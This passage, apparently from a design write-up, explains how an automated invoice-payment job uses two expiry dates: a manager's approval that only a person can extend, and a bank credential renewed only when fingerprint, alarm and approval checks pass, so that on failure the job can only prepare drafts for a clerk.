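The invoice job therefore needs two expiry dates, one for the manager's approval, which only a person can extend, and one for the bank credential, which could last two days. The day before each payment run, software renews the credential if the tool fingerprints match, no alarm is open and the manager's approval hasn't expired. If any check fails, or the renewal software breaks, the credential expires and the job can't pay. The company then has a day to fix a technical fault before the run. If the manager's approval has expired, the job prepares drafts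 for the clerk until the manager decides whether to extend it.
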